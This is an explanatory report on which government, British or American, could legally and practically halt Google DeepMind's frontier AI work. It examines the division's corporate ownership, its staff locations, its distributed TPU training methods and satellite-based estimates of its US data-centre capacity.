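# Which Government Could Actually Stop Google DeepMind's Frontier Work?

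## What is Google DeepMind, and what would count as stopping it?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence division. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Its headquarters are in London, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is American, and most of the computers it depends on are in the United States. Britain and the United States therefore each have some power over it, but it is not obvious that either could halt its frontier work alone. Frontier work means developing, training and internally using models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A halt order is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to stop some or all of that work.

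Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind as a London start-up in 2010. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* dates its incorporation to 23 September of that year. Google confirmed its purchase of the company on 26 January 2014, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. Eight days later, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, the company filed notices that all three founders had ceased to be directors, though Hassabis went on running the laboratory. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its existing research team. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, told employees that the result would be a "unit" and a "group". Google DeepMind is a division with staff in several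 legal companies, and DeepMind Technologies Limited, the English company incorporated in 2010, is only one of them. An order addressed to the English company does not automatically bind staff in California who work for a different one.

### How a model comes to exist

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. The weights start out random. Computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Later stages adjust the weights again based on scores for whole answers or finished tasks, which is how the model gets good at following instructions or writing software. This whole computation is called a training run.

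Google trains its models on chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the way it spreads a training run across them affects how easily a government could interrupt it. The trade publication DCD pieced together the method for the first Gemini models, which Google launched in December 2023. Google connected its TPUs in blocks of 4,096. The chips in each block split one copy of the model between them. Each block trained its copy on different data, and the blocks then combined their adjustments. For Gemini Ultra, the largest of these models, Google used several data centres at once. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that one reason was resilience if a site had power trouble. When hardware failed, the run recovered from an intact copy of the model in the memory of other machines, which was faster than reloading a saved file.

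The details are three years old, but Google probably still wants training runs that can survive the loss of a building. A run that can survive a power cut at one building could probably also survive a government closing that building.

When training ends, the weights stop changing and Google stores them as files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill one terabyte. That fits on a cheap external drive, and a ten-gigabit network link could move it in under fifteen minutes. Serving the model means loading a copy onto chips and passing each request through the weights to produce an answer. This doesn't change the weights, and serving one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Google can use the same weights to answer requests from paying customers or its own researchers.

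### Five things an order could aim at

The first target is command, meaning the executives who decide which models to build and how much computing each project gets. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports to Pichai, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis (2026). An order to these executives is easy to issue and could in principle cover everything, because they can tell everybody else to stop. But it works only as well as the threat behind it, because the order itself doesn't switch off any machines.

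Staff are a different matter, since a government can forbid named people, or everyone at an address, to do certain work. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, spread over London and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Losing some of them could delay its work by months, because it still needs people to do research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, but that humans remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly. The delay would be shorter if colleagues in another country knew the same code.

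A government could also order Google to delete its models' weights and code, lock them away or keep them from leaving the country. But anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so an order that misses even one copy would achieve little. The training code matters too, perhaps more in the long run, because engineers need it to build the next model.

Data centres are the hardest part of the operation to move. Google could not move a building full of TPUs abroad overnight, and officials can check from outside whether it is drawing power. Closing one would stop both the training and the serving of models at that site.

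The last place a government could intervene is access to Gemini, which customers and members of the public reach through apps and paid connections. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026. An order restricting access would forbid Google to release a model or require it to withdraw one. This is the most visible kind of intervention but, for reasons given below, it affects frontier work least.

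### Whose orders count where

A government's power over any of these depends on its jurisdiction, which is its legal authority to give orders and enforce them. Two kinds of jurisdiction matter for Google.

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and acts on its own soil, regardless of the people's nationality or who owns the property. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind moved into Platform 37, a building in King's Cross, London, that belongs to an American group. If Parliament made it a crime to work on a frontier training run there, the law would bind American and British engineers in the building alike, but it would not by itself shut down a data centre in Iowa.

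Corporate jurisdiction is a state's authority over companies formed or based under its law, and it can include what those companies do abroad. If the US government lawfully ordered Google to stop all Gemini training everywhere, no American official would need to enter Platform 37. Pichai would have to instruct Kavukcuoglu, who would have to instruct the teams in London. If Google failed to pass the instruction on, it would face penalties in the United States, where it keeps most of what it could lose.

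Britain also has corporate jurisdiction, over DeepMind Technologies, but this gives it less power than the United States has, because a subsidiary cannot direct its parent. A British order to the English company could govern what that company does, possibly including what it does overseas, but would not give anyone in London the power to switch off Alphabet's machines. US power is also limited. A parent's instruction is no defence for breaking local law, so the US government could not use its authority over Google to make London staff resume work that Britain had made a crime.

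### Four tests for a real stop

One way to tell a halt from an inconvenience is coverage, meaning how much of the frontier work the order stops on the day it takes effect. An order that ends training but lets researchers keep using the newest model covers only part of that work, as does an order that binds only the London staff.

A government may have only weeks to stop a training run, and copying a model's weights takes minutes. DCD reported that Google trained Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model of the 2023 family, in a matter of weeks. A legal power that requires three months of consultation before the first binding instruction could miss an entire run of that length.

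The order also has to remain legally in force. Emergency powers expire, courts suspend orders while they hear a challenge, and ministers change their minds or lose their jobs. If a judge lifts a halt after two weeks, it delays Google's work by those two weeks plus the time its engineers need to restart.

The remaining test is whether the company can carry on elsewhere once it has had time to respond, whereas coverage describes only the first day. If Britain closed Platform 37, some work would stop that morning. But if Google then gave the same projects to teams in California, with the same code and data centres, the closure would only have reorganised the work.

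A good result on one test does not make up for a bad one on another. Cutting the power to a single data centre is fast but narrow, while an Act of Parliament or of Congress may be broad and durable but arrive a year late. A stop has to end frontier training and the internal use of frontier models throughout Google, within days or at most a few weeks, for as long as the government intends, and leave nowhere for the work to move. An order that falls short of this demanding standard would not be a stop, but it might still be worth giving, because delay has value if someone uses the time.

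### Why blocking release is not a stop

The history of Gemini 4 suggests that keeping a model from the public would not stop Google DeepMind's frontier work. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis praised the progress of Gemini 4, then still unreleased, in a note to staff (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). On 30 September, Google introduced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). On 13 October, it released Argon generally to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A release ban on 1 October would have kept Argon from almost everyone outside Google, but Google would still have had the finished weights, the code, the chips and the staff.

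It would also have left Google with the benefits of using the model. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) relayed results that Google published on release day and so must have obtained earlier. Google software engineers who used Argon submitted over 35 percent more code through AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Argon also helped Google make a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, run 2.85 times as fast. These figures come from Google's own launch announcement, so they are presumably the flattering ones. Still, making models run faster is itself AI development, and none of these gains required outside users.

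The clearest case came on December 2, when Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) traced them to an internal version of Gemini 4. An ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. In certain larger number systems, called quadratic fields, this can fail, and an object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how particular pieces of these groups behave on average, including that, for imaginary quadratic fields, the piece corresponding to each odd prime has an average size of exactly 2. Davenport and Heilbronn had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971, and the main December paper proves it for 5.

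The work was done almost entirely inside the company's own systems. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) described how Cogentic, the program that coordinated the AI agents, worked. A controller split the problem into several lines of attack, which separate agents pursued in parallel. Some reviewing agents then checked each draft for errors, while others compared drafts for shared blind spots. Intermediate results that survived went into a permanent ledger, along with the dead ends. Cogentic first found a much better upper limit for the average, then a fixed limit, then a proof that the average exceeds 1, and finally the exact value.

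Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University in Canada and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided the project. But according to 新智元, Pagano extracted the central idea from the proof only after the agents had completed it. He turned that idea into a more general method and gave it to the agents, which used it to produce the second paper. The proof checker Lean verified the main theorems of both papers.

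This is frontier work by any reasonable definition. A model that the public could not use produced new knowledge, some of which was fed back in as the starting point for more. A ban on releasing that model would not have delayed the theorem.

A release ban would cost Google revenue, and it is a sensible response if the fear is that strangers will use a model to break into computer networks. But Alphabet can fund research from Search, YouTube and its cloud business for a long time, and a release ban does nothing about dangers that arise inside the laboratory. To stop the December project, a government would have had to forbid Google from serving the model internally as well as selling it. The order would also have had to cover Google Research, a separate part of the company that built Cogentic jointly with Google DeepMind. An order that named only Google DeepMind would have left some of the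 people who knew how to run Cogentic free to continue.

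## Who owns, commands and staffs Google DeepMind?

A court or minister cannot serve an order on Google DeepMind itself, because it is a division with no legal existence of its own. The order has to name a company or a person, and the right one is hard to identify. The English company that carries the DeepMind name has no employees. Its directors do not run the laboratory, and the executive who does works in California.

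### The chain of companies

DeepMind Technologies has an English parent, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Companies House records that the parent has held at least 75 percent of the votes, and the right to appoint or remove directors, since 4 November 2019. Until then, the register listed Alphabet Inc. directly. According to DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind Holdings owns all of the company's share capital, which is a single share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny.

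In the same accounts, the directors describe Google LLC as an "intermediate parent undertaking" and Alphabet as the ultimate holding company. Google LLC is the American company that operates Search, YouTube and Google's cloud business. XXVI Holdings, a Delaware company that Alphabet formed in 2017 to hold its shares in Google, sits between Google LLC and Alphabet. The directors do not say which company directly holds the shares in DeepMind Holdings. It may be Google LLC or a company between the two.

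Disclosure rules in both countries allow this gap. A British company must register whoever controls it, but this does not extend to unlisted foreign companies, so Google LLC need not appear on the register. Alphabet must publish a list of subsidiaries with its annual report, but American rules let it leave out those that would not be significant even if combined. The list therefore need not show the chain of ownership between Google and an English research company whose turnover is well under one percent of Alphabet's.

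This gap probably makes little difference to a halt order, since Alphabet controls whatever company fills it. A sister company could cause more trouble, because an order that named only DeepMind Technologies would not bind it. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a summary of British filings, shows one under DeepMind Holdings.

Alphabet is publicly traded, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half the votes together through shares that carry ten votes each. Ultimate control of the English company therefore rests with two Americans who are not on its board. Brin also came out of retirement to help with AI, and a DeepMind engineer quoted in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026) described him as "incredibly hands-on".

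### A company that sells research to its owners

DeepMind Technologies' only business is supplying research and development to other Alphabet companies. The figures below come from its 2024 accounts, which the directors approved in July 2025. Private companies have nine months to file, so the 2025 accounts were due by the end of September 2026.

| £ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover, all from other Alphabet companies | 1,527 | 1,325 |
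| Administration expenses | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Part of those expenses that went on staff and related costs | 826 | 1,012 |
| Profit after tax | 113 | 174 |
| Dividend paid to DeepMind Holdings | 175 | 0 |

The company charges its costs plus a margin. In 2024 its turnover exceeded its administration expenses by about 19 percent, up from 10 percent the year before. Alphabet companies are its only customers and its main suppliers, so its profit mostly reflects how the group divides income between countries for tax and does not show whether the research makes money.

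Other Alphabet companies pay the researchers and engineers and bill DeepMind Technologies for the staff costs. "The Company's workforce is directly employed by other Alphabet group companies," the directors wrote. The accounts contain no headcount and do not name the employers. In May, after two unions had asked to represent the London staff, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "Google UK" had received the letter. Google's main British company is therefore probably the legal employer of most of the London staff. A British order that forbade only DeepMind Technologies to do frontier work would leave the employer free to put the same people on the same project under another company's name.

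DeepMind Technologies has almost no equipment either, so dissolving it would not switch off any TPUs. At the end of 2024 it owned furniture and fittings worth £176,000 and had written its computers, which cost £709,000, down to zero. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 845 kilowatts, presumably mostly to light, heat and run its leased offices. A large AI data centre draws at least a hundred times as much power.

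DeepMind Technologies' non-staff costs fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attributed the overall fall in expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group, but did not explain what the charges were for. They were most likely for computing. If so, another Alphabet company took over the computing bill in 2024, and DeepMind Technologies then supplied little more than labour.

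It is also unclear who owns the research. Under its accounting policy, DeepMind Technologies transfers control of its services to the customer as it performs them. Its only recorded intangible asset is £1.2 million of goodwill, with no software, patents or models. The customer normally owns the results of contract research, and that is probably the case here, but the agreements that would settle it are private contracts within the group. For a government trying to halt the work, who holds the model weights matters more than who owns them.

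The company also holds little that a British court could seize. Of its £687 million in assets, £459 million was money that other Alphabet companies owed it. Another £212 million was tax it expected to get back from the British state. Britain could refuse to pay that, but the loss would matter little to Alphabet, which had $350 billion in revenue that year. The directors relied on a written promise of financial support from Google LLC to show that the company could go on paying its debts. A fine on DeepMind Technologies would be a serious penalty only if the law scaled it to the turnover of the whole group.

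### What the directors can decide

The board has two members, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, another summary of the British register, shows that one director lives in the United States and the other in Ireland. Yi is an attorney at Google's offices in New York and also sits on the board of DeepMind Holdings. Companies House lists only one other director there, Paul Manicle, a regional controller in Dublin. These directors work in company administration, and nobody who leads a research team in London is on either board.

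The directors have considerable power on paper. English law puts them in charge of the company's business and requires them to use their own judgement, so they could in principle end its contracts to supply research. They also approve the accounts and decide whether to pay dividends.

The directors of DeepMind Technologies supervise very little research in practice. The company's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* says it delegates everyday decisions to management. Managers report on research collaborations and legal compliance to the Alphabet board, and the directors receive the same information. If Yi and Bohan decided that frontier work was too dangerous, DeepMind Holdings could replace them, and the researchers, who are not employed by DeepMind Technologies, would carry on working.

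The strongest evidence that the company and the laboratory are separate comes from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. This was the largest change in the laboratory's history, yet in that year's accounts, DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), the directors wrote that it "had no impact on the operations of the company". They were probably right, because the English company went on supplying labour while responsibility for deciding how to use it shifted within a division that is not a legal entity.

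Alphabet and Google executives appoint the head of Google DeepMind, set its budget, and divide computing power between its projects and other uses. They could close the laboratory without a vote by the board of its English company.

### The failed attempt at independence

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years for more autonomy. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they believed a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they expected to build. DeepMind's managers told staff that spring that Google had ended the talks.

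The founders had little bargaining power. They had sold their shares in 2014, so they could not force a separation by vote. They also needed Google's money, because an independent DeepMind would have had to find somebody else to pay for its researchers and chips. The 2024 accounts still include £1,115 million that the company's owners contributed without taking new shares, and accumulated losses of £559 million even after recent profits. The founders could have resigned and taken colleagues with them, but Google would have kept the code and the computers.

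DeepMind instead got influence within Google, which Google could take back. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) presents Google's account of Hassabis's later career alongside another, in which he demanded and won more control after Google's image generator embarrassed the company in 2024. But this authority came from Pichai, and no shareholder agreement or charter protected it.

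Google DeepMind's managers can argue, delay or resign, but they have no legal veto over instructions from California. A laboratory with its own charter might have been able to refuse such instructions. This matters for any plan that relies on London to slow or stop the work.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. In messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Hassabis would advise on models and research, work with Pichai on strategy, and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

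Hassabis has less power as chair than the title suggests. Pichai's message gave him a role advising Kavukcuoglu but no authority to overrule him. The chair of a company presides over a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Google DeepMind is not a company, and Hassabis has not been a director of DeepMind Technologies since 2014.

The change completed a shift that had started earlier. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) described a June 2025 memo in which Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and announced that he would move from London to California. He then reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis as chief technology officer. Constantin wrote in August 2026 that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, Google's headquarters, within the past year and that oversight of Gemini had moved with him. Nolan also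 placed him there. Since August he has reported only to Pichai.

Hassabis seems to have given up Gemini well before he gave up the title. He told staff that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Google says he stepped back because he preferred science and long-term strategy to running a large organisation, but three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change was part of a shift of power from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that Hassabis and much of the division's leadership would stay in London, and that the division would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

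Both accounts could be true, and the motive hardly matters for a halt order. Before the move, an official in London could have summoned the man who ran Gemini to a meeting across town. Now the two people who can order a Gemini training run to stop, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, work in California. British ministers can still put pressure on senior people in Platform 37, some of whom presumably run parts of Gemini. But executives in the United States have to issue any instruction to the whole division, or at least let it stand.

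### Where the staff are

Google does not publish how many Google DeepMind staff work at each office. The best total is about 6,000 for 2025, and the best London figures come from a dispute about trade unions.

In May 2026, London staff who objected to Google's military contracts asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* reported over 1,000 workers in the campaign. Google refused recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, said roughly 1,000 people in product-focused jobs would qualify. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026)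 put the number at 1,200 in December.

These figures count the people the unions want to represent, and the two sides have argued over who belongs in that group. If it excludes managers or researchers who do not work on products, London has more staff than the unions' figures. According to Ground News' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain. That is only a loose upper limit, because many of them must do unrelated work.

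The accounts offer another way to estimate the number. DeepMind Technologies has no branches outside Britain, so most of the £1,012 million that other Alphabet companies charged it for staff in 2024 was presumably for people who worked in Britain. If the average person cost £500,000 a year, counting salary, shares and taxes, that sum would cover about 2,000 people. At £400,000 it would cover about 2,500, and at £600,000 about 1,700. These averages are guesses, and the total includes some "related costs" that are not pay, so the true number could well be lower.

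The evidence suggests that 1,200 to 2,500 people, or 20 to 40 percent of the division, work in Britain. A quarter to a third seems most likely. Of the other offices, the American ones probably have the most staff, since Google Brain was based in Mountain View.

Google DeepMind, which Hassabis called the "AI engine room of Google", does both pure science and Gemini work in London and California. This is less convenient for a government than a clean split between the two places would be. Roughly 1,000 people in London have product-focused jobs, and Gemini is the laboratory's main product, so many of them must work on it or on things that depend on it.

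The union campaign might also let staff stop some work without any government's involvement. Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as tools that would let armies automate killing. Winning the ballot would not give them that right, because recognition under British law obliges an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to anything more. The campaign is about how armies use the models, and nothing in its published demands would stop Google from training them.

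### The departures of 2026, and what contracts can prevent

Google DeepMind lost an unusual number of senior people in 2026. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two more AlphaFold researchers from London, also joined Anthropic. In August, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to found a company called Discovery Loop. Nolan reported that Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le were joining Dean. According to Constantin, Kavukcuoglu was by then the only co-lead of Gemini still at Google.

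Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including burnout, better offers from rivals, and the hope of getting rich when those rivals went public. Some people also resigned over Google's Pentagon contract. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the Hassabis and Dean announcements were unconnected, though they came on the same day.

Discovery Loop shows that frontier work can leave Google DeepMind and still keep ties to Google. The new company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing. An order that named Google DeepMind, or even every English company with DeepMind in its name, would not apply to Discovery Loop, though an order to Google about its data centres might.

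Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff with non-compete clauses, which bar them from joining a rival for a set time after they leave. The period was commonly six months for people who worked on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers, whom Google kept paying during that time. British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. California law voids them in almost every case, so a researcher in Mountain View can usually resign and start at a rival the next week.

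Notice periods are a smaller obstacle. British law requires employees who have been in a job for a month to give at least one week's notice, and contracts for skilled staff often require one to three months. Google does not publish its notice terms.

None of this would help a government much. A non-compete clause keeps a London researcher from joining OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't stop Google from giving that researcher's project to colleagues in California or offering the researcher a transfer there. The clause could prolong the effect of a British halt on the wider industry, because people who resigned in frustration might have to sit idle for months. But Google can release anyone it likes from the clause.

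### How much of the work needs London?

Some of the work done in London could be done elsewhere. If all the staff there stopped working, perhaps a quarter to a third of the division's human work would stop. A training run already under way could probably continue, because engineers in other offices could monitor and repair it. Work that only a London team understands, such as a new training method it has not finished writing up, would suffer most.

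The departures of 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on this. Between June and August, Google lost most of the people who had led Gemini and some of London's best-known researchers, but it still released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. That is good evidence that the project did not depend on any one of them, but weaker evidence about London as a whole. Google was already training Gemini 4 by early August, so much of the hard thinking may have been done. Losing a thousand ordinary engineers who know how the systems fit together would also be very different from losing a dozen famous people.

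The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro are a reason to doubt that staff are easy to replace. The model missed several release dates in the summer of 2026, while Google had all its offices and nearly all its people. Three engineers blamed a failure to give coding enough priority the year before. If a mistake about priorities can delay work by months, losing a quarter of the staff overnight could too, as managers work out who knew what and reassign the projects.

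A reasonable guess is that Google could restore most of the lost work within six months, with about a tenth of its frontier capability still missing at that point. The missing share could plausibly range from almost nothing to about a quarter. It would be higher if the London teams know a lot that nobody elsewhere does, and lower if AI agents can take over much of the engineering. A list of staff by office and project would narrow the range considerably, and a government seriously planning a halt would want to demand one from Google first.

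## Where are the Gemini models trained and served?

Most of the computers that Google DeepMind's London staff use are elsewhere. Google does not publish where it trained any Gemini model, but the evidence points strongly to a few very large sites in Ohio, Iowa, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Google runs the finished models in a wider range of places, and at least one of them runs in Britain.

### How one training run fills several buildings

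Google groups its TPUs into pods of chips connected by fast direct links. The largest pod of Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, has 9,216 chips, according to *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (Marini, 2025). Links between pods are slower, so each pod trains its own copy of the model and exchanges only adjustments with the others.

A pod of Google's newest training chips has 9,600 chips, more than twice as many as the pods used for the first Gemini models. To make a training run many times larger, Google has to add pods, and a single building eventually runs out of space or electricity. Kurian gave this as a second reason for spreading Gemini Ultra over several sites, but told DCD that Google does not disclose the number of sites.

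*Gemini* (2023) reports that the network between Google's data centres was fast enough for synchronous training, in which all the pods finish a step and combine their adjustments before starting the next one together. This keeps every copy of the model identical, but one slow pod delays all the others.

Training was still synchronous two years later. Google trained the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) in more than one data centre, using several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, an earlier generation than Ironwood. When hardware failed, which happened several times an hour, the software dropped the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continued with the rest. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the older system, and the run kept about 97 percent of its speed while the slice recovered.

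Google has not said whether a training run would survive the sudden loss of a whole site, such as from a government closure. If the run stopped, engineers could probably restart it from a saved copy at the remaining sites within hours or days, but it would be slower because it would have fewer chips.

In the system that trained Gemini 2.5, a single program coordinated all the chips, so someone at Google with the right permissions could presumably end the whole run from London or California. A government that can compel that person doesn't need to know where the data centres are. Without that power, it would have to find and close enough of them to stop the run.

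### Training across distant regions

Synchronous training gets harder as sites get farther apart, because every pod has to wait for a large exchange of data at each step. In April 2026, a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published a way to avoid this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. DiLoCo is short for "distributed low-communication".

The method divides the chips into groups called learners, which can be in different regions. Each learner has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, calculates how much each learner's weights have changed since the last exchange. It averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared version of the model, and sends the result back. It handles one fragment of the model at a time, so the network never has to carry the whole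 model at once. Once a minimum number of learners have reported, the syncer waits briefly for others and then goes ahead without the rest.

Learners that have lost chips count for less in the average. Text enters a model in small pieces called tokens, and the syncer weights each learner by the tokens it has processed since the last exchange, multiplied by its tokens per step:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

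Suppose two learners each take ten steps. One processes 1,000 tokens, while the other has lost half its chips and processes 500. Multiplying each learner's tokens by its tokens per step gives weights of 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and 500 × 50 = 25,000, so the damaged learner has a quarter of the other's influence. A learner that stops responding has none, and training continues without it.

The team simulated training runs with up to 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average. At that size, a chip fails about every 13 seconds. A conventional run, even one able to drop broken slices, used 40 percent of its capacity for useful work. With 16 learners, the figure was 86 percent, and at least part of the system was training 99 percent of the time.

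The real experiments were much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide, and finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In other tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. The method also let older and newer TPUs work on the same run.

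A model with a trillion weights is more than 80 times as large as the one in the four-region test, and its learners would have to exchange correspondingly more data. Douillard did not say that Google had used the method for Gemini, so it may have played no part in Gemini 4. If the method works for a model with a trillion weights, closing one region would slow a run roughly in proportion to the chips lost. A run could also include sites on other continents, since links of a few gigabits per second cross oceans easily.

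Google is already selling the hardware for very large training runs across several sites. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, said that a new network could connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre, or about 14 of the newest pods, and more than a million across several sites. At 134,000 per data centre, a million chips would need at least eight data centres. Google has not said that it has trained a model on a million chips.

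### What satellites show

Google does not name the data centers behind its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies the chips as TPUs but does not give sites or numbers of pods. The best public figures on Google's sites therefore come from outsiders, especially Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts first look for candidate sites in news reports and satellite images. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it. The analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that they estimate how much electricity the computers can use. They check their estimates against local permits, which often list backup generators and cooling towers. For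 one building in Omaha, the estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

The next step is more of a guess. Epoch assumes that Google filled each building with the chips it was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Epoch then multiplies the likely number of chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic and divides by the speed of an Nvidia H100 to get H100-equivalents, a unit that allows comparisons between sites with different chips.

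The table combines Epoch's pages on seven operating sites: *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Pryor (North)* and *Google Lincoln*. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling.

| Site | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 | 339,000 | August 2026 |
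| New Albany, Ohio | 333 | 324,000 | September 2026 |
| Columbus, Ohio | 303 | 332,000 | September 2026 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | September 2026 |
| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 | 101,000 | October 2026 |
| **First five sites** | **1,347** | **1,295,000** | |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 368 | 637,000 | September 2026 |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | 141 | 198,000 | September 2026 |
| **All seven sites** | **1,856** | **2,130,000** | |

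The first five sites hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and Pryor and Lincoln bring the total to about 2.1 million. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Errors at different sites may not cancel out, because the estimates rely on the same model and the same guesses about chips. The true total for these seven sites is probably between 1.5 million and 3 million.

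A data center's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion each have 237 megawatts, but Epoch estimates that Council Bluffs has more than three times Papillion's computing capacity because its chips are newer. Google could therefore add a lot of capacity by replacing old chips, without adding a building or power line that outsiders could notice.

Pryor is the largest site, and its figure is the least reliable. Until September, Epoch AI counted 26,000 H100-equivalents there, all in one building. It then added about 611,000 for a converted warehouse, after drone footage showed the warehouse's cooling fans spinning. Epoch's page lists only two old types of TPU, v5p and v5e, which could not supply that much computing from 368 megawatts, so Epoch must have assumed newer chips for the warehouse. If the warehouse held Ironwood chips at the density Epoch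 estimates for Lincoln, it would add about 440,000 H100-equivalents.

An independent estimate for Ohio is close to Epoch's. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 500 megawatts for AI at Google's sites around Columbus. Epoch's two Ohio sites total 636 megawatts.

### Is this where Google trains Gemini?

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of six of the seven sites and names no user for Lincoln. Satellite images can show that a building is giving off heat, but not whether its chips are training Gemini, answering search queries or running a paying customer's work. A building full of TPUs may not be used for Gemini at all. For example, Epoch's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 Ironwood TPUs at the end of October at a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner, and Anthropic is one of Google DeepMind's main rivals.

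Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its entries are in the United States. If it has found a similar share of Google's chips, Google has more than 4 million H100-equivalents, and over half of them are not in the table. Some of the missing chips are abroad, and others are at other American sites. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* lists South Carolina, Texas, Oregon and Nevada among the places where customers can rent TPUs.

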